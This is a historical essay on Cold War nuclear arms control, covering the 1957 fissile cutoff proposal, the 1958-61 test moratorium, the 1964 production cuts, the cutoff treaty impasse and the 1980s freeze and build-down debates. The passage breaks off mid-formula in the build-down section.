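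The United States did not take up the Soviet offer. The National Security Council discussed disarmament at four meetings between 26 May and 14 July, according to the documents listed in the U.S. State Department's *Review of Basic Disarmament Policy*. At the Geneva summit in July, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed "open skies", under which the two countries would exchange military blueprints and let each other photograph their territory from the air. On 6 September, his disarmament adviser, Harold Stassen, told the subcommittee that the United States was placing a reservation on its earlier positions, which meant that it no longer stood by them but did not formally withdraw them.

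That winter Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the United Nations, wrote to Stassen that the reservation covered conventional reductions, the prohibition and reduction of nuclear weapons, and the staging of a disarmament plan (*Letter From the Representative at the United Nations (Lodge)*). He called the reservation "clumsy" and wanted to drop it. He also warned that the government was under growing pressure to say whether it favoured prohibiting nuclear weapons "even as an ultimate objective", and he could find no answer in Stassen's latest policy paper.

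Lodge had just helped win a 56 to 7 General Assembly vote giving priority to open skies. He attributed this success partly to linking inspection with a limited measure of disarmament, which had answered the Soviet charge that the Americans were interested only in inspection. His letter suggests that the charge had been doing damage.

The case for moving away from the earlier plans was the technical difficulty of checking that a state had eliminated its nuclear weapons. In December 1955 one delegate in the United Nations (1955) debates said that an approach based on this difficulty had overtaken a staged plan on which the powers had reached considerable agreement, and had become the main source of controversy.

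Both sides then changed their demands. In March 1956 the Soviet Union proposed conventional reductions without nuclear disarmament. In the United Nations (1956) record, a Western delegate complained that Moscow had once wanted nuclear disarmament at the beginning and now wanted to drop it altogether, while the West had "always insisted that it should come at the end". A plan printed in Hansard (1956) that April called for recruiting the first inspectors before a freeze, which would begin with each state declaring its forces and conventional weapons. This baseline declaration would not have revealed a hidden nuclear bomb.

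### The cutoff proposal of August 1957

In 1957 the Americans looked for a limited first agreement, and Stassen had to persuade Britain and France as well as the Soviet Union. *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, April 20, 1957* mentions people in allied countries who opposed the idea because they thought it would help Germany reunify.

On 29 August the United States, Britain, France and Canada presented *Proposals for Partial Measures of Disarmament*, which James Lay, the National Security Council's secretary, later circulated as an annex to *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*. The four governments concentrated on fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium that make a nuclear explosion possible, and no longer proposed to eliminate all nuclear weapons. A board of experts would design an inspection system. One month after the board certified that the system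 was in place, the parties would use all newly produced fissile material for peaceful purposes only. After this cutoff, they would transfer agreed amounts of their existing material to peaceful uses.

The parties could still make bombs from the material they already had. That was a large gap, but it meant the agreement could start before inspectors had found every old bomb. Inspectors would need to watch the known production plants and look for secret ones, a much smaller job than accounting for a decade of past production. The nuclear powers that later stopped making fissile material for weapons did so without waiting for such inspections.

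The proposal also linked the cutoff to nuclear testing. The parties would suspend tests for 12 months once they had agreed on the necessary controls, and for another 12 months if those controls were working and they were making satisfactory progress on inspection for the cutoff. This would give states a reason to help set up the inspections if they wanted the test suspension to last, but a reason to hinder them if they wanted to resume testing.

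For the Soviet Union, this order had the same drawback as Baruch's. The United States had the larger stockpile and would keep adding to it until the experts were satisfied. The cutoff would then preserve much of the American lead, unless the agreed transfers were large and the United States gave up more than the Soviet Union. The wait could also have been long. Stassen's staff had estimated in 1955 that a broader inspection scheme might need 20,000 to 30,000 observers on the ground, far more than Lodge had expected.

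The Soviet Union, which wanted a test ban without these conditions, rejected the package. The subcommittee adjourned in September 1957 and never met again.

### Whether the order was the real obstacle

In 1946 the order of steps was a serious obstacle, and it would have been one even if the United States and the Soviet Union had both sincerely wanted an agreement. Only the United States had atomic bombs, so any timetable had to either remove its advantage or leave the Soviet Union exposed to it. It is doubtful, however, that both governments wanted an agreement. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* describes Soviet records in which Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable.

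By 1955 the order of steps can explain much less of the failure to agree on a treaty. If order had been the main obstacle, a concession on it should have brought the two sides closer. The Soviet Union made such a concession in May, when it accepted the Western threshold for nuclear elimination, but by September the United States had suspended its support for the plan that contained the threshold.

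Each government blamed the other's bad faith. In the White House's *Statement by the President* (1956), Eisenhower put the blame solely on the Soviet refusal of dependable safeguards. The Soviet collection's editors at the Marxists Internet Archive claim that Washington had tolerated the Anglo-French plan only because it hoped Moscow would reject it. Both were writing for the public and had obvious motives. Lodge's letter is better evidence, because it was top secret and he had no wish to help the Soviet case. After his government had spent nine years discussing when to prohibit nuclear weapons, he could not tell from its policy whether it wanted to prohibit them at all.

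The Americans had a respectable reason to retreat, since the Soviet government had just conceded that inspectors could not find everything. But Washington had known this since at least November 1945, when the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that no system of safeguards could by itself guarantee against secret production by a nation bent on aggression. The difference by 1955 was the size of the stockpiles. In 1946 there had been only a few bombs to count, but ten years of unrecorded production had made it possible to hide a whole arsenal, so the long argument over the order of steps had itself helped to make verification harder.

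Unwillingness is therefore the better explanation for the failure of 1955, but the Soviet offer might still not have led to a treaty. The Soviet proposals of May 1955 were vague about what inspectors could enter and when, and Moscow refused aerial inspection again in February 1956. Nutting had told the Commons that the control organ was "the nub of the whole question", and the two sides had still not agreed on it.

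## Halts declared without inspection in nuclear testing and fissile material production

In 1957 the Western powers refused to stop making fissile material until a board of experts had certified an inspection system. A year later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons without an inspection system, and in 1964 they announced that they would make less fissile material, again without inspection. The test halt lasted less than three years, and the Soviet tests that ended it included the largest nuclear explosion in history. The production cuts started unevenly, but by the mid-1990s all five of the older nuclear powers had stopped making fissile material for weapons.

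### The test moratorium of 1958

In the summer of 1958 scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out how a network of monitoring stations could detect violations of a test ban. On 22 August President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for one year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. In his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, Eisenhower said that a test suspension was not in itself disarmament and would be significant only if it led to other measures, such as limits on fissionable material for weapons.

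The Soviet Union went on testing for a few days after the talks opened on 31 October. *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (Eisenhower, 1958) made these tests public on 7 November. The United States had detected them without inspectors in the Soviet Union. Eisenhower's offer to suspend American tests had depended on the Soviet Union not testing, so it no longer bound him, but he kept to it, and the Soviet tests stopped.

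Both sides had now stopped testing while their diplomats discussed how to verify the halt. In August 1959 Eisenhower extended the American moratorium to 31 December, and Britain did the same. The Soviet government announced the next day that it would not test again until another country did, Time reported. The Americans therefore had to choose between testing first, which would look bad, and letting the halt continue without an end date.

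The State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting* records Vice President Richard Nixon's warning that extending the halt week by week could amount to an indefinite moratorium. Thomas Gates, a senior defence official, said the country's whole defence rested on nuclear weapons and the country had to be able to experiment for safety. He also asked whether any release of nuclear energy counted as a weapons test. The moratorium had no agreed text, so each government answered such questions for itself.

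### The dispute over underground tests

An explosion in the atmosphere spreads radioactive debris that aircraft can collect thousands of miles away. An underground explosion may release nothing that foreign observers can collect, so the main evidence is the shaking of the ground, and a small explosion can look like a small earthquake. Kennedy's *Statement by the President on Nuclear Test Inspection* (1962) described the American solution, in which an international organisation would operate seismic stations, decide which events were suspicious and send inspectors to a limited number of them.

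The number of visits needed depended on the size of the smallest test that the negotiators wanted to catch. The number $N$ of earthquakes in a year with a magnitude of at least $M$ roughly follows

$$\log_{10} N = a - bM,$$

where $a$ depends on the region and $b$ is close to 1. Lowering the threshold by one unit of magnitude therefore brings in about ten times as many earthquakes. Suppose a country has 100 earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75 and the stations cannot identify a fifth of them. Inspectors then have 20 suspicious events to consider. At magnitude 3.75 they have at least 200, and probably more, because weaker signals are harder to identify. The Soviets suspected inspectors of spying, so a technical argument about seismographs was also an argument about how many foreigners could enter the country.

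By the end of 1959 the experts had quarrelled openly. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) blamed "politically guided Soviet experts" for refusing to consider the seismic evidence seriously. He said the United States would be free to test after the moratorium expired on 31 December, but would announce any resumption in advance. Meanwhile it would continue weapons research, including "laboratory-type experimentation". The day after the statement, the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed and tested American weapons, was drafting a reply to inquiries about how ready it was to resume testing (AEC, 1959).

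In February 1960, President Eisenhower proposed ending nuclear tests in every environment where effective controls were already possible (Eisenhower 1960, *The President's News Conference*). Small underground tests would have remained legal until the science improved. The United States and the Soviet Union had not agreed on a treaty when the Soviets resumed testing.

### The Soviet tests of 1961

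At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it began on 1 September. President John F. Kennedy authorised underground tests on 5 September. In a televised address on 2 March 1962, printed in The White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), he counted more than 40 Soviet tests in two months, most of them in the atmosphere. He put one at 58 megatons (58 million tons of TNT), though later estimates are closer to 50. He announced that the United States would begin atmospheric tests in late April unless the Soviet Union first signed a treaty that provided for inspection. He said that Americans now knew enough about secret preparations "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

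Kennedy's account of the Soviet gains was fairly measured, although he was justifying his own tests and so had a reason to make those gains sound large. He said that over half of the Soviet tests were for developing new weapons, and that others were for trying out existing weapons or studying how nuclear explosions would affect radar and missile defences. He judged that the series had not given the Soviet Union nuclear superiority, but that Soviet laboratories could build on the data for two or three years.

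Kennedy's figures for large weapons show how much a short series of tests could achieve. The Soviet Union carried out 14 tests of about one megaton or more that autumn, raising its total from 16 before the moratorium to 30. The American total was 20, so in two months the Soviet Union went from four tests behind to ten ahead. The number of tests is only a rough measure of what a laboratory has learned, and Kennedy claimed that American technology in smaller weapons was still unmatched.

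### What inspectors could have prevented

The inspection system under discussion in Geneva would have made little difference in September 1961. Its purpose was to detect secret underground tests, but the Soviet Union announced its test series and exploded most of the bombs in the atmosphere. The preparations, which Kennedy said had been under way for many months, surprised the Americans, but seismic stations cannot detect preparations. The moratorium did not forbid them either, and Eisenhower had openly reserved the right to continue weapons research.

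The Soviet resumption of testing was therefore a case of breakout. Kennedy said in his speech that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never happen, or keep large laboratories on standby in case another nation broke an agreement. If the Soviet government could do both, it would gain from any halt that it could end whenever it chose. A treaty with inspectors would have had the same weakness, although withdrawing from a treaty is usually slower and more embarrassing than ending a moratorium.

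It is less clear that the Soviet Union broke a promise. The American moratorium had formally expired in 1959, and the Soviet pledge lasted only until another country tested. France, an American ally, had tested its first bomb in February 1960 and several more by the following spring. Read literally, the pledge left the Soviet government free to resume. But the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had said in 1960 that a nation that broke the moratorium would force others "to take the same road", so he knew that the halt depended on mutual restraint. The stronger complaint is that his diplomats kept negotiating in Geneva while his engineers prepared the tests.

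The moratorium still had some value. For almost three years the three largest nuclear powers added no fallout to the atmosphere, and neither side improved its weapons through testing. Without it, the Soviet Union would probably have tested throughout those years too. The halt disadvantaged the United States only to the extent that the Soviets were better prepared when it ended.

Kennedy kept his vow less strictly than he had worded it. In January 1963 he postponed underground tests in Nevada during new talks. Kennedy (1963) insisted in *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* that he would not accept another indefinite moratorium and that the test programme remained ready. That August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It did not provide for inspectors, because the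 parties could monitor those places by national technical means. Underground tests, which had caused the dispute, remained legal.

### The announcements of April 1964

The United States began the production cuts on its own. In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson ordered a 25 percent cut in enriched uranium production and the closure of four plutonium reactors, according to *LBJ will cut budget, nuclear output* (Smith, 1964). He challenged the Soviet Union to do the same.

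Johnson was willing to let inspectors confirm the closures, and the State Department's *Notes of Meeting* records his advisers' discussion of how they might do so. Three of the reactors were at Hanford, in Washington State, and one was at Savannah River, in South Carolina. The Savannah River reactor was essentially the same as four others that would keep running, so a tour inside would reveal too much. Secretary of State Dean Rusk and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara suggested that an inspector could stand in the doorway and see whether anyone was working there, or measure the electricity going in. This was a simple way to verify a halt, but it would not have prevented a restart, and those at the meeting agreed that the United States could still start the reactors again.

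The Soviet government did not accept the offer. Khrushchev replied in March without mentioning inspection, and the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament* records his ambassador's remark that traditional Soviet policy was "no inspection without actual disarmament". The governments agreed instead to make separate announcements. The Americans and Soviets made theirs on 20 April, and the British prime minister, Alec Douglas-Home, supported them in Parliament the next day.

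| | Enriched uranium | Plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Production to fall by 40 percent, including earlier cuts | Production to fall by 20 percent, including earlier cuts |
| Soviet Union | A reduction, with no figure | Two large new reactors cancelled |
| Britain | Military production already stopped in 1963 | Military production ending gradually |

The American figures come from the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Johnson had in mind a baseline and a four-year period for the uranium cuts, so an outsider with access to American records could in principle have checked them. The Soviet position was much vaguer. Shortly before the announcement, Khrushchev said in *Oral Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Johnson* that he would decide the size of the Soviet reduction based on the total production of all the NATO countries, and that he knew nothing about French plans.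 He called the cuts useful but limited, and "not a disarmament measure".

Some members of Parliament asked about enforcement, including the Liberal leader Jo Grimond, who raised the absence of any policing (Hansard 1964). Douglas-Home answered that nobody had thought inspection necessary: "It suits everybody, so nobody will be tempted to break it." The *Editorial Note* lists foreign reactions, including approval from India, dissatisfaction from France and a Chinese complaint that the Americans had deceived the Soviet Union.

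### What the three governments did afterwards

The United States went further than it had announced and stopped producing highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1964, although it continued to make plutonium for weapons until the late 1980s. It already had an enormous arsenal, and Johnson later presented the cutback as an example of being "realistic about our needs" while keeping clear nuclear superiority.

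Britain had also decided that it had enough weapons material. A February 1964 report in Papers Past quoted a defence paper explaining that the material could be returned and used again, and that production could resume if the country needed more. Britain also received uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, from the United States in exchange for plutonium from civil reactors. Hansard (1970) records a defence minister's confirmation that military uranium production had not restarted. But Hansard (1985) records Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher's admission that plutonium production had stopped for a period after 1964 and then restarted for a time to meet "a further defence requirement". Douglas-Home had told Parliament that production was ending but had not promised that it would never restart.

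The Soviet record looks worse, at least for uranium. *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia* (Podvig, 2011) reconstructs the growth of the four Soviet enrichment plants from equipment, dates and published plant histories. Enrichment capacity is measured in separative work units, which express the effort needed to raise the share of uranium-235. Podvig's estimates add up to about 5 million units a year in 1963 and 13 million in 1971. By his figures, a million units could produce almost 5 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium, so the potential output rose from roughly 24 tonnes a year to 62.

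The Soviet Union later used much of this capacity to make fuel for power stations and for export, rather than uranium for weapons. But most of those power stations opened after 1970, and the exports began in the 1970s. Unless the plants stood partly idle, the Soviet Union probably made more uranium for weapons in the late 1960s than it had in 1963. It is difficult to call this a violation, because Khrushchev gave no figure and lost power in October 1964.

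Khrushchev may have kept his pledge to cancel two plutonium reactors. Nuclear Engineering International dates the start of two reactors at Seversk, a closed city in Siberia, to 1964 and 1965, but these could already have been under construction at the time of the pledge, which could have covered two others. Podvig lists no new Soviet reactor for making plutonium after 1965. Even so, the existing reactors went on making plutonium for weapons for decades.

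### Closing the last Russian reactors

The Soviet Union stopped producing highly enriched uranium in 1988 and announced the decision a year later. France stopped producing plutonium for weapons in 1992, and China is thought to have stopped around the same time, although it never declared a moratorium. In March 1994 Russia agreed to close its last three plutonium reactors. The Los Angeles Times article *Russia Agrees to Close Reactors, End Production of Plutonium* described Russia as the last of the five declared nuclear powers to stop producing fissile material for warheads.

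Closing the reactors took another 16 years. Diakov (1994) reports in *The Cessation of Production of Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Russia* that by 1994 Russia had shut down 10 of its 13 plutonium reactors, but the remaining three also supplied heat and electricity to nearby cities. In June of that year Russia and the United States signed an agreement to close them by 2000. According to Kudrik (2001), Russia would not let the agreement enter into force until there was another source of energy. A joint study in 1995 recommended converting the reactor cores so that they would stop producing weapon-grade plutonium but still heat the cities.

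A new agreement in September 1997 adopted this plan. It also allowed each country to monitor the other's closed reactors, and American monitors to check the plutonium Russia had made since the halt. But the conversion made little progress, and Russia's nuclear regulator had doubted it from the start. Bellona (2001), an environmental organisation, expected the three reactors to keep making 1.5 tonnes of plutonium a year for at least five more years. At that rate, they would have made 12 tonnes between the original deadline of 2000 and the first closures in 2008.

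This continued production didn't break the Russian halt, which applied only to making plutonium for weapons. From 1994 Russia stored the new plutonium instead, according to Podvig (2008). But the stored plutonium was still suitable for bombs, so other countries had to trust Russia's statement about its purpose until monitoring began. Inspectors can confirm that a reactor is shut down much more easily than that a government will never use a particular container of plutonium.

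The United States eventually solved the heating problem by paying for conventional power stations. World Nuclear News' *US announces Russian military plutonium milestone* describes the American-backed work to replace the reactors' heat and power in Seversk and Zheleznogorsk. The two reactors at Seversk closed on 20 April and 5 June 2008, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (2011). The International Panel on Fissile Materials (2010), a group of independent experts, reported on 13 April 2010 that the last reactor, at Zheleznogorsk, was about to close.

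### The cutoff treaty and existing stocks

In 1993 the United Nations General Assembly called for a treaty to make such halts permanent and verifiable. In March 1995 the Canadian diplomat Gerald Shannon proposed terms for negotiating it at the Conference on Disarmament, a body of 65 states in Geneva. The treaty would ban the production of fissile material for weapons and be "effectively verifiable". The members disagreed about whether it should also cover existing material, so Shannon left the question open and said any member could raise it during the negotiations.

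The Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, so each member has a veto over the proposed treaty to end production of fissile material for weapons. A committee met for a few weeks in 1998 but produced no text. In 2009 the members agreed to start work, but Pakistan then blocked it. Pakistan argues that a production halt would preserve India's advantage. India has a large quantity of plutonium from power reactors that are not under international inspection, and a 2008 exemption from nuclear trade rules lets it import uranium for its civil programme, which leaves more of its own uranium for weapons. Pakistan wants the treaty to cover existing stocks as well as new production.

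A country with large stocks gives up very little by stopping production. In 2010 Russia had about 760 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, by Podvig's estimate, and expected to have about 655 tonnes after finishing a programme to dilute surplus material and sell it to the United States as reactor fuel. At 20 kilograms per warhead, 655 tonnes is enough for more than 30,000 warheads. Pakistan has a few tonnes of highly enriched uranium and well under a tonne of plutonium. In the early 2020s the world held about 1,250 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, most of it owned by Russia and the United States, and about 550 tonnes of separated plutonium, over half of it civilian.

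Pakistan's objection is a reasonable complaint about the treaty's terms but a weaker argument for delay. India also continues to produce material while the talks are blocked, so Pakistan gains from waiting only if it produces faster than India. Large reductions by the nuclear powers would not change the balance between the two countries either. Russia committed 500 tonnes of weapons uranium to the American fuel programme, which had no effect on that balance.

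Including stocks would also make the treaty much harder to verify, because inspectors would have to establish how much fissile material each country had made over several decades. *Verifying Deep Reductions In Nuclear Forces* (1999) describes a method that uses changes in the permanent parts of a reactor to estimate how much plutonium it has produced, with an error of perhaps 10 percent. The same study reports that the United States made just over 100 tonnes of plutonium for weapons and that its records differed from a physical count by 2.8 tonnes. The discrepancy probably came from poor measurement rather than theft, but that much plutonium would be enough for several hundred weapons.

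Estimates of Russian uranium are even less certain. *Consolidating fissile materials in Russia’s nuclear complex* (2009) put the stock in 2008 at 950 tonnes, with an uncertainty of at least 30 percent. Podvig's later estimate has a margin of error of 120 tonnes, enough for 6,000 warheads at 20 kilograms each. Even an honest Russian declaration that could be wrong by that much would do little to reassure a country as small as Pakistan.

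In 2004 the United States decided that effective verification of a fissile material cutoff was unrealistic, and in 2006 it proposed a treaty without international inspections. It returned to supporting a verified treaty in 2009. China supports negotiations on the terms of the 1995 Shannon report but has resisted declaring a moratorium in the meantime, partly on the ground that nobody could verify one. Without a moratorium, China also remains free to produce more material if it wants a larger arsenal. By 2025 the Conference on Disarmament had still not begun sustained negotiations.

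### Why surplus made the production halts last

A country that ended the test moratorium could learn something valuable very quickly. The Soviet Union nearly doubled its experience with megaton weapons within two months of resuming tests. Russia would have gained much less by restarting production of weapon-grade uranium. The Soviet Union made about 1,250 tonnes of it in almost 40 years, or roughly 32 tonnes a year. If Russia had secretly returned to that rate for a year after 2013, it would have added about 5 percent to a stock already far larger than its arsenal needed. According to the 2009 estimate, only about 350 of Russia's 950 tonnes of highly enriched uranium were in warheads in service or in storage. In 2008 Podvig thought it extremely unlikely that Russia would ever need to resume production.

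The differences between countries support this explanation. In 1964 the United States had more uranium than it needed and stopped making it for weapons, while the Soviet Union, still catching up, expanded its plants. Britain stopped making plutonium when it had enough and restarted when it needed more. Pakistan, which thinks it has too little, refuses to stop.

The main alternative explanation for the halts of the 1990s is the end of the Cold War, but its effect is hard to separate from that of surplus. Better relations allowed Russia and the United States to dismantle thousands of warheads, which made the material in them surplus. Similarly, when the two countries declared testing moratoria at the start of the 1990s, they had already conducted hundreds of tests and had much less to learn from another one. Those moratoria lasted more than thirty years, far longer than the one of 1958, although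 the treaty banning all tests never entered into force. Surplus doesn't protect a halt if a government decides that it needs a much larger arsenal, or a new kind of weapon that it can't develop without testing.

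## The nuclear freeze debate of the 1980s over halting first or reducing first

In 1980 the American arms control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and then negotiate reductions. President Ronald Reagan, who took office in January 1981, wanted reductions before any halt. Both said that any agreement must be verifiable, so they disagreed mainly about whether to halt before reducing. Much of the debate was still about verification, because a freeze would have covered factories and warheads that no earlier agreement between the two countries had tried to check.

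### Forsberg's proposal

Forsberg had once worked as a typist at SIPRI, the Stockholm institute, where she learned that test ban talks had broken down with the Americans insisting on seven inspections a year and the Soviets offering three. She wondered why they had not compromised on five, according to a book excerpt published by Macmillan. In 1979 several American peace groups wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union did not. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* recounts that Forsberg told them most Americans would support a halt by both countries. That December she began drafting her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". She said in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* that the goal had to be "simple, effective and bilateral".

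The freeze would have stopped nuclear tests, the assembly of warheads and the production of fissile material for weapons. It would also have stopped the testing, production and deployment of nuclear missiles and of new aircraft designed mainly to carry nuclear weapons. According to *The Nuclear Freeze*, a National Academies account of the arguments on both sides, each country could still have repaired its existing weapons, replaced worn-out missiles with others of the same type, and built new submarines to carry existing missiles. Supporters would also have let some reactors keep making tritium, a gas that is used in hydrogen bombs and decays by half every 12 years. Without new tritium, the supply would have shrunk by about 5.6 percent a year, and the halt would slowly have become a reduction.

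Forsberg wanted to halt first mainly because talks on reductions might take years, and by then the weapons about to enter production would be in service. The United States was developing the MX, a land-based missile with ten warheads, the Trident II submarine missile, and the Pershing II, a shorter-range missile for Europe. These were "counterforce" weapons, accurate enough to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos, and freeze supporters expected the Soviet Union to match them. If an attacker aimed two warheads at each silo, the 1,000 warheads on 100 MX missiles could threaten 500 Soviet silos, but 200 Soviet warheads could destroy all 100 MX missiles. In a crisis, each government would have a reason to fire before it lost its missiles.

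Forsberg also thought the two arsenals were roughly equal, so a freeze would not put either country at a disadvantage. She included production because a country that stopped only deployment could stockpile missiles and deploy them quickly if the agreement collapsed. According to the Call's figures, given in the encyclopedia article *Nuclear Freeze campaign*, the two countries already had about 50,000 nuclear weapons and planned to build 20,000 more.

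The proposal quickly became popular. In an April 1982 poll, 74 percent of Americans supported a verifiable freeze by both countries, and that November voters approved versions of it on 25 of 28 state and local ballots.

### The case for reducing first

On 31 March 1982 Reagan rejected an immediate freeze, saying the Soviet Union had a "definite margin of superiority". He supported a resolution by Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner that called for a freeze after reductions to equal and much lower levels. In May he proposed first reducing each side's ballistic missile warheads by at least a third, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). The Strategic Arms Reduction Talks, which eventually produced the START treaty, opened in June.

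Whether the Soviet Union was ahead depended on what one counted. The table combines figures from The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour of 4 October 1983 and from two secret papers, *Build-down Paper* and *NSC Meeting on Build Down*, that William Clark, the national security adviser, sent to Reagan that year.

| What is counted | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles on land and at sea (NewsHour) | 1,572 | 2,348 |
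| Bombers (NewsHour) | 410 | 345 |
| Missile warheads deployed (Clark) | 7,300 | 7,900 |
| Missile warheads, with 10 on each Poseidon missile (Clark) | under 7,500 | 8,990 |
| Missile warheads, with 14 on each Poseidon missile (Clark) | 8,800 | 8,800 |

A Soviet lead of about 1,500 warheads disappeared if the Poseidon, an American submarine missile, was credited with the most warheads it had carried in tests instead of a more typical load. None of the warhead counts includes bomber weapons, in which the United States was stronger. Even critics who thought the Soviet Union was ahead on every other measure agreed that the United States had more strategic warheads in total. Reagan's claim of a definite Soviet margin was therefore weak as a description of the whole balance, but it was stronger for Europe, where about 600 Soviet intermediate-range missiles faced no comparable American ones.

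Some critics accepted that the two sides were equal but still opposed a freeze, because it would preserve weapons that were vulnerable to attack. The United States could not have replaced its missiles in silos with ones that were harder to hit. Forsberg's freeze also did not cover air defences or anti-submarine weapons, so the Soviet Union could have become better at stopping American bombers and submarines while the United States could not improve them. Supporters replied that neither threat was serious yet and that existing bombers could use better jamming equipment. This answer would have been reasonable for a freeze of five or ten years, but less so for one lasting decades.

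Reagan also said that a freeze would remove the Soviet Union's incentive to negotiate, because the American programmes that Moscow feared would already have stopped. Supporters of the freeze thought that both governments would take reductions more seriously once the arms race was over. At first, the talks gave Reagan's argument little support. According to Clark's September paper, the limits that Moscow had proposed by late 1983 would have let it deploy more than 11,000 ballistic missile warheads, far more than it had. The prospect of new American missiles had not yet led Moscow to offer reductions, although most of those missiles were still years from deployment.

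Critics also argued that a freeze would take at least as long to negotiate as a reduction treaty. Supporters pointed out that negotiators had already settled many of the details in the talks on a test ban and on SALT II, a 1979 treaty limiting missiles and bombers that the Senate never approved. The critics were probably right about how long a freeze would take to negotiate. According to the National Academies account, the Reagan administration had not settled, even internally, how to verify its own START proposal, which would have been easier to check than a freeze. But slow negotiation was also a problem for reducing first, because the United States and the Soviet Union took nine years to sign START and both could keep building while they talked.

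### What satellites could and could not check

Supporters of the freeze thought that a total ban would be easier to verify than a set of limits. One reason was the simpler rule, under which any new missile of a banned type is a violation. The other was that a secret programme needs many things besides the weapon itself, including nuclear material, factories, test flights, support equipment and trained crews. If $p_i$ is the chance of detecting activity $i$, and the chances are independent, the chance of detecting at least one activity is

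$$P = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i).$$

Suppose a weapons programme involves five activities and the other side has a 20 percent chance of detecting each. If all five are banned, the chance of catching a violation is 67 percent. If a partial freeze leaves three of them legal, the chance falls to 36 percent, because seeing a legal activity is little evidence of a violation. These figures assume that the chances of detection are independent, which they would not be in practice, because a careful cheat would try to hide everything at once. The exceptions for repairs and replacements would also have given some factories a lawful reason to stay open.

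National technical means worked best for monitoring tests and deployments. Satellites and radars could observe missile flights, new silos and submarines under construction. Seismic stations could detect most underground nuclear tests, and negotiators had already worked out inspection procedures for doubtful cases. The Reagan administration, however, did not think a test ban was verifiable. According to Clark's *Build-down Paper*, American intelligence agencies rated their monitoring best for fixed launchers, less good for aircraft and mobile launchers, and weakest for warheads and bombs.

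A halt to production was harder to verify. The plants that made plutonium and enriched uranium were large and well known, so satellites could show with high confidence whether they had closed, but power reactors that stayed open would need international inspectors. Supporters thought satellites could also show whether the known missile factories had stopped work. But satellites could not show what was happening inside a building or rule out a small secret factory elsewhere. The administration said that even very intrusive inspections would give little confidence that warhead assembly had stopped, and many experts who had defended the verification of earlier treaties shared this concern. Cruise missiles were also a problem because the same missile could carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

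Supporters answered that secret production would hardly matter. Each side had 20,000 to 30,000 warheads, so 500 hidden ones would add about 2 percent. They also argued that a new missile would be too unreliable for a first strike without test flights, although a country could still have secretly made copies of a missile it had already tested. The argument about warhead numbers was strong in the 1980s but would have weakened if the freeze had led to deep reductions, because 500 hidden warheads would matter far more beside an arsenal of 1,000.

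In December 1983 the freeze campaign changed its approach and asked Congress to suspend funding for nuclear tests, and for testing and deploying new ballistic missiles and anti-satellite weapons, as long as the Soviet Union stopped the same activities. Each country could observe most of these activities from outside the other's territory, so both could have stopped before agreeing on inspections and then negotiated over production. The campaign lost some supporters in Congress because, under the new plan, members could no longer support the freeze and also vote for the MX missile.

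### The House resolution of May 1983

In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202. Freeze supporters gained seats in the November elections, and on 4 May 1983 the House passed a new version by 278 to 149. The nonbinding resolution called for American negotiators to pursue "an immediate, mutual and verifiable freeze" and then reductions.

Opponents had spent nearly two months trying to change the freeze resolution. An amendment letting Reagan choose between a freeze and his own proposal failed by 215 votes to 209, according to Papers Past's *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea*. Shortly before the final vote, opponents won an amendment by Representative Elliott Levitas, by 221 to 203. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reported that it set a deadline for the reductions, a "reasonable specified period" whose length the negotiators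 would decide. Both sides in the House agreed that the amendment would end the freeze if the reductions did not happen in time.

The Levitas amendment addressed Reagan's objection about incentives. If the Soviet Union liked the frozen balance, it would have to accept reductions to keep the freeze. But a government that wanted to resume building could refuse every offer until the freeze expired. The United States had several new weapons nearly ready, and Reagan believed it was behind, so it was at least as likely as the Soviet Union to want the freeze to lapse. Negotiators could have reduced this danger by making the end of the freeze depend on which side was blocking reductions, though each would have blamed the other.

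Other amendments made the resolution easier to support but less clear. Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* lists one provision that let each side replace weapons one for one with the same type, and another that let the United States modernise and deploy its weapons until both countries had ratified an agreement. The House also added air defences to the freeze, which answered one of the critics' objections but gave inspectors more to check.

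In a statement, Reagan called the Levitas amendment "especially welcome" but described the rest of the resolution as ambiguous and inconsistent (Reagan Library, 1983). In October, the Senate voted 58 to 40 to set aside a freeze amendment. The same month, the Soviet Union formally proposed a comprehensive freeze at the United Nations. Compliance would be monitored mainly by national technical means, with additional measures "if necessary". The Reagan administration dismissed the offer as propaganda.

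### The build-down

Some senators wanted to reduce the arsenals without halting production of new weapons. In January 1983 William Cohen, a Republican from Maine, proposed in the Washington Post that each side eliminate "two older, less stabilizing weapons" for every new one it added. Senators Sam Nunn and Charles Percy joined him in promoting the idea, which became known as the build-down.

If a country starts with $W$ warheads and retires $k$ old ones for each new one, then after adding $n$ new warheads it has

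$$W - (k-1)n.$$

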